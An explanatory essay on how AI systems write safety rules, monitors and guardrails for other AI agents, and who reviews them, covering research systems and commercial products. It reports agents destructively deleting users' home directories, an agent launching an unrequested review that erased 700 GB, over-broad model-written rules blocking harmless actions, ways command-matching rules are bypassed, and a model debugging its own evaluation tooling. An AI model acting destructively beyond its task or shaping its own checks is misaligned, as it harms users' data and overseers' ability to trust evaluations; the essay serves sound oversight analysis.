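# Who reviews the safety rules that AI systems write for other AI systems?

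## What is a safety rule for an AI agent, and what does reviewing one involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. A language model receives an instruction, plans a step, and asks other software to carry it out. This request, known as a tool call, might be to run a command, edit a file, send a message, or move money. The model uses the result to plan the next step, and the process repeats until the task ends. Because nobody has to type the commands, an agent can delete a folder or pay the wrong person before anyone has looked. Safety rules exist to limit this, and AI systems now write some of those rules for other AI systems, often with a person approving the result. How useful that approval is depends on what a rule does and what it takes to check one.

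"Safety rule" is an umbrella term for constraints, monitors and patches. A constraint is a condition under which software blocks an agent's action or sends it to someone for approval. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing constraints. In its opening example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so this payment is fine, but a new colleague might have the same name. The constraint has a trigger (the agent is about to make a transfer), a check (the recipient is not a verified family member) and an enforcement (pause and ask the user). Other enforcements stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan.

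A monitor is a program or model that watches an agent's actions and flags or stops some of them. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews actions in place of the user. A reviewer can read a constraint, but mostly has to test a classifier to learn what it stops.

A patch is a change to an agent's code, instructions or existing safety rules, meant to remove a fault. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that edits agents' rules automatically. In its example, a rule that flagged every network call raised false alarms on nine harmless scripts that used a package manager, a program that fetches software libraries, so the patch exempted package managers.

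### An exception for temporary files

Ma and colleagues also sketch a case about deleting files, in which even a very simple rule change can go wrong in several ways.

The starting rule blocks destructive file commands. Typical ones are `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder with everything in it and asks no questions, and `os.remove`, which deletes a file from inside a Python program. The rule also stops agents from clearing away their own temporary files, which nobody wants to keep. So the system proposes an exception:

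block if the command is destructive AND the target is not a temporary file

A later edit closes a different hole. Python has another way to delete a whole folder, `shutil.rmtree`, and the original check did not recognise it. The system adds a second branch:

block if the condition above holds OR the command uses `shutil.rmtree`

In Ma and colleagues' terms, adding the exception "tightens" the rule because the rule now applies to fewer actions, but the agent is allowed to do more than before. A reviewer who sees only a one-line summary such as "tightened the deletion rule" could easily think the agent is now more restricted.

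Some systems do not permit this kind of edit. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a deny rule covers every `rm` command, an allow rule for temporary files has no effect. Anyone who wants the exception has to rewrite the deny rule, which is clumsier but makes the weakening easy to see.

### What the reviewer has to ask

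**Which actions does the change now allow?** It allows every deletion that passes the check for temporary files, whether or not the files are temporary, so somebody has to read the check. They need to find out whether it tests the folder, the file's ending or a variable, and how it handles a command that lists several targets. Simon Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets look like ordinary project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the user's entire home directory. A check that only needs one target to be temporary would allow such a command if it also listed a single scratch folder.

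An AI agent can misjudge which files are temporary, and in 2026 this happened more than once. In July Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most commonly, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to create a temporary directory, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had given the agent full access, without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an August case in which a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken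 a profile folder for a misplaced backup and erased it. In both cases the model had mislabeled the folder, so a check that relied on the model's label would have allowed the command.

**What did the rule never cover?** The old rule does not cover `shutil.rmtree`, and a reviewer who reads only the proposed exception will not see that gap, because the exception leaves it unchanged. Anthropic warns of the same weakness in Claude Code, whose command rules match the text of a command. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic advises users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent words the command.

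**Who is harmed if the rule allows too much or blocks too much?** If the rule allows a dangerous deletion, the owner of the files loses them, perhaps for good. If it blocks a harmless one, the agent stalls, a person has to answer another prompt, or the disk slowly fills up. The second kind of harm is milder, but it pushes people to ask for exceptions.

In *Bad news*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot (2026) describes how his agents kept filling his disk by dumping gigabytes into `/tmp`, the standard folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable to build a mechanism to clean up after them, but found its first script over-complicated. The model then launched an unrequested adversarial review of its own design, and a safety classifier downgraded the work first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 spotted a real danger: a symbolic link in `/tmp`, which is a pointer to data stored elsewhere,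 could lead the script to delete that data. It wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it on the home directory. The test deleted the directory, some 700 GB of data according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

Guillemot says the safeguard did not work. *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the safeguard passed its test and correctly marked the home directory as off limits, but that a step meant to clean up the test's leftovers then reused a variable that still held the home directory's path. The Tom's Hardware headline also mentions a "variable collision", so this account is probably the better one. If so, a reviewer could have read every line of the new rule, found it correct, and still missed the fault, because it was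 in throwaway test code that few people would think of as part of the rule.

### Counting the errors

A false negative is a dangerous action that a rule lets through. A false positive is a harmless action that it blocks. Two ratios summarise them:

precision = dangerous actions blocked ÷ all actions blocked

recall = dangerous actions blocked ÷ all dangerous actions

Recall is the catch rate of a rule, and the same figure works for a human or AI reviewer who looks for faulty items.

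Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. Among the dangerous actions, 14 are ordinary destructive commands run on important files, 2 are destructive commands run on files that only look temporary, and 4 use `shutil.rmtree`. Among the harmless actions, 26 delete real temporary files, 4 delete other unwanted files with ordinary commands, 5 use `shutil.rmtree` on disposable folders, and 45 delete nothing.

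| Version of the rule | Dangerous, blocked | False negatives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block destructive commands | 16 | 4 | 30 | 16/46 = 35% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Add the temporary-file exception | 14 | 6 | 4 | 14/18 = 78% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Add the `shutil.rmtree` branch | 18 | 2 | 9 | 18/27 = 67% | 18/20 = 90% |

The exception removes 26 false alarms but lets two more dangerous deletions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what those two deletions destroy. Precision and recall don't measure that, and neither does F1, a common score that combines them by taking their harmonic mean. Here the exception raises F1 from 0.48 to 0.74. The system of Ma and colleagues ranks candidate edits by F1 first, so on these figures it would rank the exception above leaving the rule alone. A person who cares more about lost files than about interruptions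 might reasonably reject the exception.

Rules written by human experts also stop harmless actions and miss dangerous ones. Ma and colleagues tested one expert rule set on agents that run code and another on simulated household robots. The first produced 31 false positives and one false negative (precision 54%, recall 97%). The second produced no false positives but missed 35 of 52 dangerous runs (precision 100%, recall 33%). Around half of the runs in their data were dangerous. The share is presumably much lower in everyday work. This would reduce the precision of any rule that produces false positives, even if its error rates stayed the same, because it would have more harmless actions to stop by mistake.

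Wang and colleagues found both errors in rules written by OpenAI's model o1. When asked to protect critical configuration files, o1 sometimes wrote rules that covered only the files named in its examples. Its rule to prevent unsafe pouring by a robot banned all pouring, including onto houseplants.

### Approving an action, a rule or a process

People use the word "approve" for quite different decisions. In one Claude Code prompt, for example, the agent asks to run `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests, and the user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again", "Yes, and switch to auto mode", or "No".

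A plain "Yes" approves a single action, which is the usual purpose of a permission prompt. The person can see the whole command, and the harm from a mistake is limited to what that one command does.

Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a rule, which Claude Code saves to a settings file and applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. If the command chains several others, one answer can save up to five rules. Anthropic limits the risk by offering this option only when the prompt can display everything it would allow. Still, the person is deciding about commands that the agent has not yet written, and an error in a rule repeats until someone notices it. In the invented set, the exception allowed two extra dangerous deletions per hundred actions. If agents perform 10,000 such actions a week, one sign-off (a person's recorded approval) leads to 200 extra dangerous deletions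 a week.

Switching to auto mode hands later decisions to a classifier, which is close to approving a process. When AI systems write the rules, that process consists of the examples the system learns from, the score used to choose between candidates, and the point at which it stops. In the system of Ma and colleagues, a new version replaces the old one if it scores better on labelled examples, and the loop has no step where a person reads the edit. In the deployment they have in mind, the labels would come partly from users who approve or reject single tool calls, so careless clicks on prompts could become evidence for a weaker rule. A mistake in the process affects every rule it produces, and is the hardest kind to see because each rule may look normal on its own.

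A good argument for approving rules instead of individual actions is that a stream of prompts tires people out. For this reason, course slides from UT Austin recommend setting an agent's permissions once, deliberately, instead of clicking through prompts. One careful decision about a rule may well be worth more than many hurried decisions about individual commands, but someone needs to check that it was made carefully.

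### Who can review, and a provisional test

A rule change can be checked by a person, another model, a test or a mathematical proof, or not checked at all. In Wang and colleagues' design, software may generate rules "for user review and approval". A model and a test checked Guillemot's delete script. Claude Code has a mode that skips all permission prompts, which Anthropic says to use only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

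Where the reviewer is a person, a provisional test of meaningful sign-off has three conditions:

1. The reviewer understands the item.
2. The reviewer has the time and the authority to refuse it.
3. The reviewer would refuse a bad one.

The law has tests of its own, and they do not always match this one.

Understanding the temporary-file exception means being able to state which deletions it makes possible, including any its author did not intend. Feeling that one understands it is weaker evidence. Ten practitioners rated the rules from Ma and colleagues' system, giving them an average of 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding. But they saw the correct verdict on each case before rating the rules, and they were asked to judge explanations, not to find a bad rule.

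The last condition is the hardest to establish, because the reviewer may never have faced a bad item. A reviewer who approves everything makes no mistakes as long as every item is good. An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have given it whatever the item contained. Even a competent, well-rested reviewer can start rubber-stamping after learning to trust the machine, which is called automation bias. Only a bad item, either a real one or one planted as a test, can show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping or actually checking.

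Guillemot does fairly well on this test. He looked at the first script and told the model he disliked it. The script that preceded the loss came later, from a review he had not asked for, and he does not mention approving it in his account.

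## How do AI systems write safety rules for other AI systems?

Guillemot's delete script came out of one improvised session. Researchers have also built systems that routinely produce safety rules from a policy document, a developer's request, an incident or a log of past decisions. Some require a person to approve every rule, while others put rules into effect without human review.

### From a policy document

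Many companies already have written policies, which a model can translate into code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM Research system that does this before an agent goes into service. One example is an airline's cancellation policy, which lets customers cancel any booking within 24 hours, or whenever the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers need travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation.

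A language model links each of these conditions to the tool it governs, here `cancel_reservation`. It copies the supporting sentences and invents requests that obey or break the policy, such as one from an uninsured economy passenger who wants to cancel after 36 hours. A model then turns these requests into tests, writes code to pass them, and keeps rewriting the code until it passes or the attempts run out. The finished code, a "tool guard", runs just before the agent uses the tool. If it finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

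A domain expert can review the list of conditions, the code, both or neither. An interface for reviewing the list shows which sentences of the policy are still uncovered. This is useful because the model's main weakness is leaving things out. GPT-4o's links had a precision of 0.88 but a recall of 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the passages the researchers linked by hand. When the researchers padded the policy with irrelevant text, F1 fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that an expert can strike out a wrong passage more easily than find a missing one. A missing passage also gets no test, because the tests come from the same list.

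Guards built on the researchers' own list passed 82% of the hand-written tests on average, compared with 75% for fully automatic ones. The automatic guards still raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5% on 22 simulated tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that writes security rules for an AI agent using an application's product requirements, technical designs and source code. A model picks out the sentences that state a security rule and sorts them into allowed and forbidden inputs and outputs. A second model checks the result. The system then adds examples and turns the rules into prompts for another model, which judges the agent's inputs and outputs. Security engineers must review the prompts and approve them, reject them or ask for changes.

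The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had written for a human-resources application and 19.4% of those for a security operations centre. No other model found more than 18% in either case. Newer models would probably do better, but the engineers' response is worrying regardless. They asked for changes to the prompts for both applications, then deployed the prompts after minimal edits. If those prompts came from drafts with this many gaps, the engineers either thought the missing rules were unimportant or corrected the drafted rules without checking whether any were missing. In tests, GPT-4o judged between 68% and 73% of messages correctly with these prompts.

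Some policies concern the order of actions, such as confirming who a customer is before opening an order. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, which expresses such policies as logical formulas and blocks any tool call that would break one. Writing the formulas takes expertise, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them from the plain text of a shop's policy, and tested the result without an approval step. The agent scored 100% for compliance and completed 42.11% of its tasks, the same results as with hand-written formulas. Claude had, however, added some unnecessary checks.

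Agent-C guarantees that the agent obeys the formulas, whoever wrote them, but not that the formulas match the policy, so the perfect compliance score is less impressive than it looks. A reviewer would have to check the match, and one of the paper's examples suggests how hard that can be. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts the original method or any payment name that contains the text `gift_card`. Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it omits the requirement that the gift card already exist. Another formula may well catch invented gift cards, but someone who reviewed this one alone would need to compare it with the policy word by word to notice the omission.

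### From a request

With AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, a developer without a policy document can tell a model what the agent must not do. The model receives a description of the agent and its tools, three rules written by developers and, in most of the experiments, some examples of dangerous tasks. It returns a rule and a Python function that carries out the rule's check. A user asked to approve the result has to read the function too, because the rule may contain only the function's name.

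The experiment seems to have had no such review, so its figures describe the rules as o1 wrote them. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs, 95.56% of the dangerous household tasks and the violations in five of eight traffic scenarios. The paper's abstract gives the household rules a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the two labels look swapped. The body of the paper describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall, and uses harmless tasks only to calculate the other figure. If 70.96% is the precision, about three in ten of the blocked tasks were harmless. The rules therefore probably miss few dangerous tasks but often block harmless ones, the opposite of what the abstract suggests.

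In *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a model writes new code for each case. The operator provides a request, such as keeping administrative staff out of a hospital's laboratory database, and a few worked examples. When someone asks the hospital's agent a question, GuardAgent compares the agent's proposed action with the request, plans a check, and writes and runs a short program to perform it. The program's output determines whether the action goes ahead.

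GuardAgent was more than 98% accurate on 316 hospital questions. On 200 web tasks, with rules such as no car rental without a driving licence, its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 93% depending on the underlying model. With GPT-4, it raised no false alarms on these tasks but missed one in five forbidden actions. Running code also avoided some mistakes that a model made when it gave its verdict directly. In one case, a model wrongly added the diagnosis database to the list of what nurses may see, while GuardAgent's program used the list as written.

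GuardAgent writes a separate program for each decision, so there is no standing rule for a person to approve. Xiang and colleagues describe no step in which a person approves the individual programs, but a person can approve the request, the worked examples and the functions that the programs may call.

*Agent Gym* (2026) describes a design with much more human involvement. An expert reviews an agent's output and explains in plain language what should change, and a model drafts a rule. Ordinary software, which the model cannot bypass, then tests the rule. The model broadens the rule if it misses the intended case and narrows it if it catches other cases by mistake, perhaps by adding a vendor's name or a range of amounts. The rule takes effect only when the expert approves it, and any revision goes through the same checks.

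### After an incident

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, borrow their method from incident response, the routine that security teams follow after a breach. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to organise a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, into an unprotected folder. AIR then takes it through four stages:

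1. Detection. After each step, the agent goes through the incident rules for the tool it has just used. One of them describes the problem in plain English: a sensitive file now sits in an unprotected folder. The agent inspects the folder and finds the copy.
2. Containment. The agent follows the instructions in the rule and deletes the copy.
3. Recovery. It confirms that no other sensitive files lie exposed, then abandons the original task.
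4. Eradication. From its plan, the tool call, the state of the folder and the incident rule, the agent writes a new guardrail. It checks every later plan against this guardrail before acting.

Nobody approves the new guardrail. Xiao and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the system adapt to new incidents without manual intervention. Writing a guardrail took about 36 seconds for agents that operate a computer through its screen, 49 seconds for agents that run code and 94 seconds for simulated household robots.

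In the example, the new guardrail blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. This covers more than the incident, and a reviewer might reasonably object, since plenty of system files are harmless. In a trial with 250 tasks, AIR ended up with only 26 guardrails. A person could have read them in one short sitting, so the number of rules did not force the choice to leave people out.

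The guardrails prevented repeat incidents. The researchers ran the same tasks three times, and incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household robot, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the computer-use agent. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence about recurring incidents but weaker evidence about new ones. In a test for false alarms, none of 85 harmless tasks set off an incident rule. But the test counted only tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, and a guardrail can also do harm by blocking a harmless plan before anything has happened.

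In the main experiments people wrote the incident rules. The researchers then had GPT-5 write them, and used its rules without correcting them.

| Agent | Incidents detected with human-written rules | Incidents detected with model-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 95.6% (542 of 567) | 84.6% |
| Household robot | 100% (143 of 143) | 96.0% |
| Computer use | 93.6% (44 of 47) | 88.6% |

The gap is largest for code, where the model-written rules missed about 15% of incidents and the human-written ones missed about 4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to validate and correct model-written rules. The same advice seems to apply to the guardrails, since a model writes those too.

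Several systems from the second half of 2026 also learn from failures, but they differ in how much evidence they need. AIR needs only one incident to create a new guardrail. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) includes instructions that forbid a model to change the guard policy, which governs how an agent interprets warnings, based on a single false positive or false negative. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a model that reads a batch of failures and writes text patterns to block similar commands. The prompt requires the model to consider whether each pattern would match a harmless task and, if so, to narrow it before finishing the rule, so the model that writes a rule is also the first to review it.

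*SHE* (2026) describes a rule bank that could help human reviewers understand why a rule exists, because it stores each rule with its rationale, its harmless exceptions and the identifiers of the runs that support it. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a system derives 15 guardrails for programming agents from runs that went wrong. Three people independently reviewed all 100 test tasks and 600 records of runs, but they were assessing how the agents behaved rather than the guardrails. A review like this could miss a bad rule if none of the tasks exposed it.

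### From logged approvals and rejections

AutoSpec, the system of Ma and colleagues behind the temporary-file exception, needs three things to start: an existing set of expert-written rules, a library of conditions that software can test, and records of agents' runs with a label of safe or unsafe on each. It then works in a loop:

1. Run the current rules on the labelled records and collect the mistakes, known as counterexamples. A false alarm means that a rule is too broad, and a missed danger means that it is too narrow.
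2. Find the conditions that best separate the missed dangers from the false alarms.
3. Use those conditions to build candidate edits. An edit can add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition or add a new branch.
4. Score every candidate on the labelled records and keep the best one if it improves the score. Otherwise stop.

The second step uses inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest logical combination of conditions that fits the examples. Because each domain has only 16 to 24 conditions to choose from, the results are short enough to read. No part of this process uses a language model.

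The paper's network rule shows the loop at work. After the exception for package managers, the rule still missed a script that stole credentials, because the script reached the network in a way that the check for network calls did not recognise. In the record of that run, two other conditions held: the agent had read credentials and it had contacted an external host. Neither held in the false alarms. AutoSpec therefore adds a branch:

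block if the existing condition holds OR (the action reads credentials AND contacts an external host)

This looks right, and a reviewer would probably approve it, but it may miss the theft that prompted it. The paper defines a rule as examining one event at a time, and Ma and colleagues note that the two conditions held at different steps of the run. The new branch would therefore catch the theft only if one of the checks looks back at earlier steps. A reviewer couldn't tell from the rule alone and would have to read the code behind the conditions or replay the run.

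The researchers tested AutoSpec on 291 hand-labelled records, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots. Its rules reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the code records and 0.93 on the robot records. The expert-written rules described earlier scored 0.70 and 0.49, so a person who insists on keeping the experts' version may be keeping the worse rule.

The headline scores are probably a little too high. The paper says they come from records held back from the learning process, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe records in the dataset, and both scores match those reported for the records used in learning. A better guide is a separate test in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and was tested on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robots, and the rules missed about one dangerous run in ten. That is still far better than the experts' robot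 rules, although the labels came from careful annotation rather than users' hurried clicks on permission prompts.

People supply the labels, the starting rules and the library of conditions, but the loop has no step for them to approve the edits. The study with ten practitioners gives only indirect evidence of whether they could. The participants compared AutoSpec's rules with an AI classifier's explanations in four scenarios. They rated the rules 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification and 4.80 for trust, against 2.73 and 2.77 for the classifier, and all ten ranked the rules as the most ready for production. Some proposed exact edits, which suggests that they understood the rules. But none of them had to find a faulty rule, so the high trust score could reflect good judgement or a pleasant format.

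*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a process in which developers or security analysts periodically review the interactions that the guardrail misclassified and decide what each one means before changing the rules. A blocked request might reflect a change in the product, in which case the list of allowed uses should grow, or it might be a new kind of attack, and a label of safe or unsafe isn't enough to tell which.

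### Faults that recur in model-written rules

Many of the faults come from the examples a model has seen. One rule in AIR's tests warned against putting a metal fork in a microwave but did not cover other metal objects. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps beyond the configuration files mentioned earlier. A rule against misplacing a lit candle did not check whether the robot was holding one. Another rule, against heating unsuitable things on a stove, allowed a kettle of wine. In the driving tests, a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

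The opposite fault is a rule too general to give much guidance. Xiao and colleagues quote one that said only that a microwave may cause a fire hazard, which makes it hard to tell which actions are dangerous and can lead to false alarms. A rule can also be precise but too crude. To prevent collisions, o1 wrote a rule that made a car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, while the human-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Both might pass a test that counts collisions, but passengers and the driver behind would notice the sudden stops. Wang and colleagues suggest using more precise requirements for the household rules and adding driving advice to the prompt for the car rules.

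Some model-written rules contain remedies nobody can carry out. GPT-5's incident rules sometimes required the agent to restore a deleted file, which is impossible if no copy exists. This fault is easy to overlook because the instruction sounds responsible. It may also falsely reassure the reviewer, since a rule that allows an action seems less risky if it also requires the agent to undo the damage.

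Rules can also fail in combination. *VEPA* (2026) deals with policies in which one rule allows an action and another, proposed separately, forbids it. Each rule may look sensible on its own, so a reviewer who receives them one at a time could approve both. Software can search for such conflicts if the rules are formal enough.

Finally, a guardrail's own code can be insecure. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports that models writing guardrail tools often focus on what the tool should detect and neglect weaknesses in the tool itself. An AI auditor checked the tools for ten categories of known software weakness. Four security researchers who had not helped develop the system then inspected the same tools without seeing the auditor's verdicts, and their findings closely matched the auditor's. An insecure tool could block everything it should and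 still give an attacker a way in, so a reviewer who tests only what it blocks would approve it.

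## Who signs off on these rules today?

Langflow, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Preloop offer software that turns plain English into safety rules for AI agents. In all three products, the person who asks for a rule will usually also approve it, and approving it means little more than switching it on. AI developers have a related problem, because their models now help build and run the checks on other models, and sometimes on themselves. Named teams or executives make the final decisions at these companies, but it is harder to find out who looks closely at the models' work.

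### Langflow: switching from "Generate" to "Guard"

Langflow lets people build AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. One of the boxes, the Policies component, turns business rules into Python code that runs before a tool call, much like the tool guards of Zwerdling and colleagues. Langflow (2026) demonstrates the component with a clinic that gives a 10% discount only to its Gold members. The user types in the rule, picks a model to write the code, sets the component to "Generate" and runs it. A side panel then lists every Python file the model wrote, and the user can edit them. After approving the code, the user switches the component to "Guard".

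The reviewer therefore sees the whole rule, which is better than a summary, but has to be able to read Python and could still easily miss some faults. Langflow recommends rules that software can check from a tool call's arguments or from information it can look up. The clinic's guard should work if it looks up the customer's membership in the clinic's records. But if it relies on an argument that the agent fills in, an agent that wrongly writes "Gold" will get the discount approved. Both versions would look sensible to someone who only checked that the code mentions Gold members and 10%.

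The walkthrough includes a review step, but the reference documentation does not. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* names no reviewer and presents Guard mode as a way to make the agent run faster by reusing existing code. The only condition for switching to Guard mode is that the project folder already contains valid guard code. Langflow recommends approval but documents no way for the software to check whether it was given.

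If the reviewer does nothing, the component stays in Generate mode, and its effect on the agent is unclear. According to the documentation, the component gives the agent guarded tools whenever it is enabled, with no exception for Generate mode, so new code may take effect before anyone has read it. Anyone who can edit the workflow can also disable the component, which gives the agent back its original tools without any checks.

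### AWS: a draft that expires after seven days

AWS has a more elaborate process. Its product sits between agents and their tools, and compares each tool call with a set of policies before letting it through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March and named security, compliance and operations teams as the people who would define the rules. They can write in English, and a model translates the text into Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. A policy goes into service through three separate requests to AWS's software:

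1. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* sends the English text to a model, along with details of the agent's tools. The model drafts one or more policies.
2. AWS's *ListPolicyGenerationAssets* returns the drafts, each with a fragment of the original text and any findings from automated checks.
3. AWS's *CreatePolicy* puts a chosen policy into service.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes automated checks for policies that allow too much, allow too little or contain a condition that can never be true. By default, the software does not create a policy if its final validation finds a problem, but the user can choose to ignore the findings.

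AWS also advises customers to review each draft and try it in log-only mode, which collects data on a policy's effects before the customer enforces it. But AWS makes policies active immediately by default, so a customer who leaves the mode setting blank will skip the trial.

The reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge the draft. AWS recommends the feature to people who would rather describe a policy than learn Cedar, and says it suits non-technical users. Some of them will then have to approve a policy in a language they chose not to learn. Cedar is fairly readable, and they can compare the policy with their own description, but that doesn't mean they can tell which actions it allows.

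The request that creates a policy has no field for an approver's name or for confirmation that anyone has read the draft. A company can limit who may send the request, but within those limits a script could generate a policy and activate it moments later without involving a person.

If nobody acts on a draft, AWS deletes it after seven days and the existing policies stay in force. Cedar blocks any action that no policy permits, so if the deleted draft would have let an agent issue refunds, the agent still can't. But if the draft would have stopped refunds that another policy permits, the refunds continue. A security team that falls behind on its reviews can therefore leave some agents with more freedom than it intended.

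### A bank's rules, side by side with their translations

AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on what an agent did earlier in a session. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how the software translates a bank's rules for a customer-service agent. The software returns each policy next to the sentence it came from and separately lists the rules it could not translate. One of these would ban wire transfers on weekends and US bank holidays. Dogwood cannot express this rule because it has no holiday calendar and cannot identify the day of the week.

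The list of untranslated rules makes some omissions easier to notice, but a rule the software overlooked when it first split up the document would be missing from both lists.

Automated validation can show that a policy is well formed, but AWS warns that it cannot confirm that the policy matches what its author meant. That judgement falls to "the person who owns the document". At the bank, this would presumably be someone on the compliance team, which maintains the rules.

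Reading the two versions side by side should help that person spot decisions the software made for the bank. One rule blocks a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The translation counts every transfer the agent attempted, including those that failed. AWS considers this the safer reading, and it probably is for preventing fraud, but a customer whose $40,000 transfer keeps failing for technical reasons could hit the limit without having moved any money. Another rule rejects any dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. The translation blocks the dispute if a detector's confidence is at least 0.2, which is the detector's default and not a threshold the bank chose.

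A third translation contains a problem that a reviewer would probably miss. The bank's rule forbids the agent to start a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for that account within the past 15 minutes. The software turns this into a permission:

permit a transfer if the agent verified the caller for the same account within the past 15 minutes

On its own, this policy works, because Dogwood also blocks any action that no policy permits. But if the bank has a broader policy that permits transfers, or adds one later, the agent could make transfers under that policy without verifying anyone. A "forbid" policy would have prevented this because it overrides any permission. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends using one for restrictions that must never be overridden.

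A careful reviewer would find that the sentence and its translation match. To see the risk, the reviewer would need to look at the bank's other policies and think about future ones, and the side-by-side display doesn't help with either.

### Preloop: applying a policy without confirmation

Preloop also applies policies to agents' tool calls. On its website, the user describes a policy, clicks "Generate", reads the result and clicks "Apply Policy". The result is in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Preloop's *Policy Generation* also describes a quicker route for people who type commands. The following command drafts a starter policy for an agent's GitHub tools, shows a preview and asks the user to confirm:

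`preloop agents starter-policy github --apply`

If the user adds `--yes`, Preloop skips the confirmation and puts the policy into effect. The software checks that a generated policy has the right format, but no person has to judge whether the policy is good before the agent starts working under it.

There is a reasonable case for this option when an agent has no policy at all. Starter policies tend to require a person's approval for tools that change things or have a large impact, so even an unread one may well be an improvement. The option is harder to defend if somebody has already chosen the agent's rules carefully.

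Preloop can also write policies from records of past tool calls. It summarises how often each tool was used, by whom and with what outcome, and a model writes rules from the summary. The reviewer gets the policy and sometimes a list of warnings. There is no mention of a link from each rule to the calls behind it, so the reviewer may have trouble telling whether a permission reflects a sensible practice or an unnoticed bad habit.

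Leaving out `--yes` is safer, because a policy that users generate but never apply has no effect. But the option makes only a limited difference, because users of other products can skip review too. A Langflow user can switch to Guard mode without opening the side panel, and an AWS customer can create a policy without looking at the draft, although Preloop's `--yes` at least makes it obvious that someone chose not to look.

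### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

When a company writes a bad rule for its customer-service agent, the rule mostly harms that company and its customers. AI developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release to everyone, so a fault in those tests could matter much more.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model's abilities and risks. It states that staff used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence the systems that measure its capabilities.

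Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is somewhat circular, because part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests and the model helped repair the infrastructure for testing it. But the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested the model, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's own systems.

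Ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger concern than sabotage for now. Anthropic warns that as models improve and deadlines stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Such approvals would fail the most basic condition for meaningful sign-off, that the reviewer understands the item.

Some faults in the evaluation process remained after the model's release. In February and March 2026, Anthropic slightly lowered three of the model's published scores because an improved system for detecting cheating had flagged answers that the original had missed. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% for a single agent and from 86.81% to 86.57% for several agents working together. Nothing in the card connects these errors to Claude's debugging, but they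 show that a team can publish results before finding all the faults in the code behind them.

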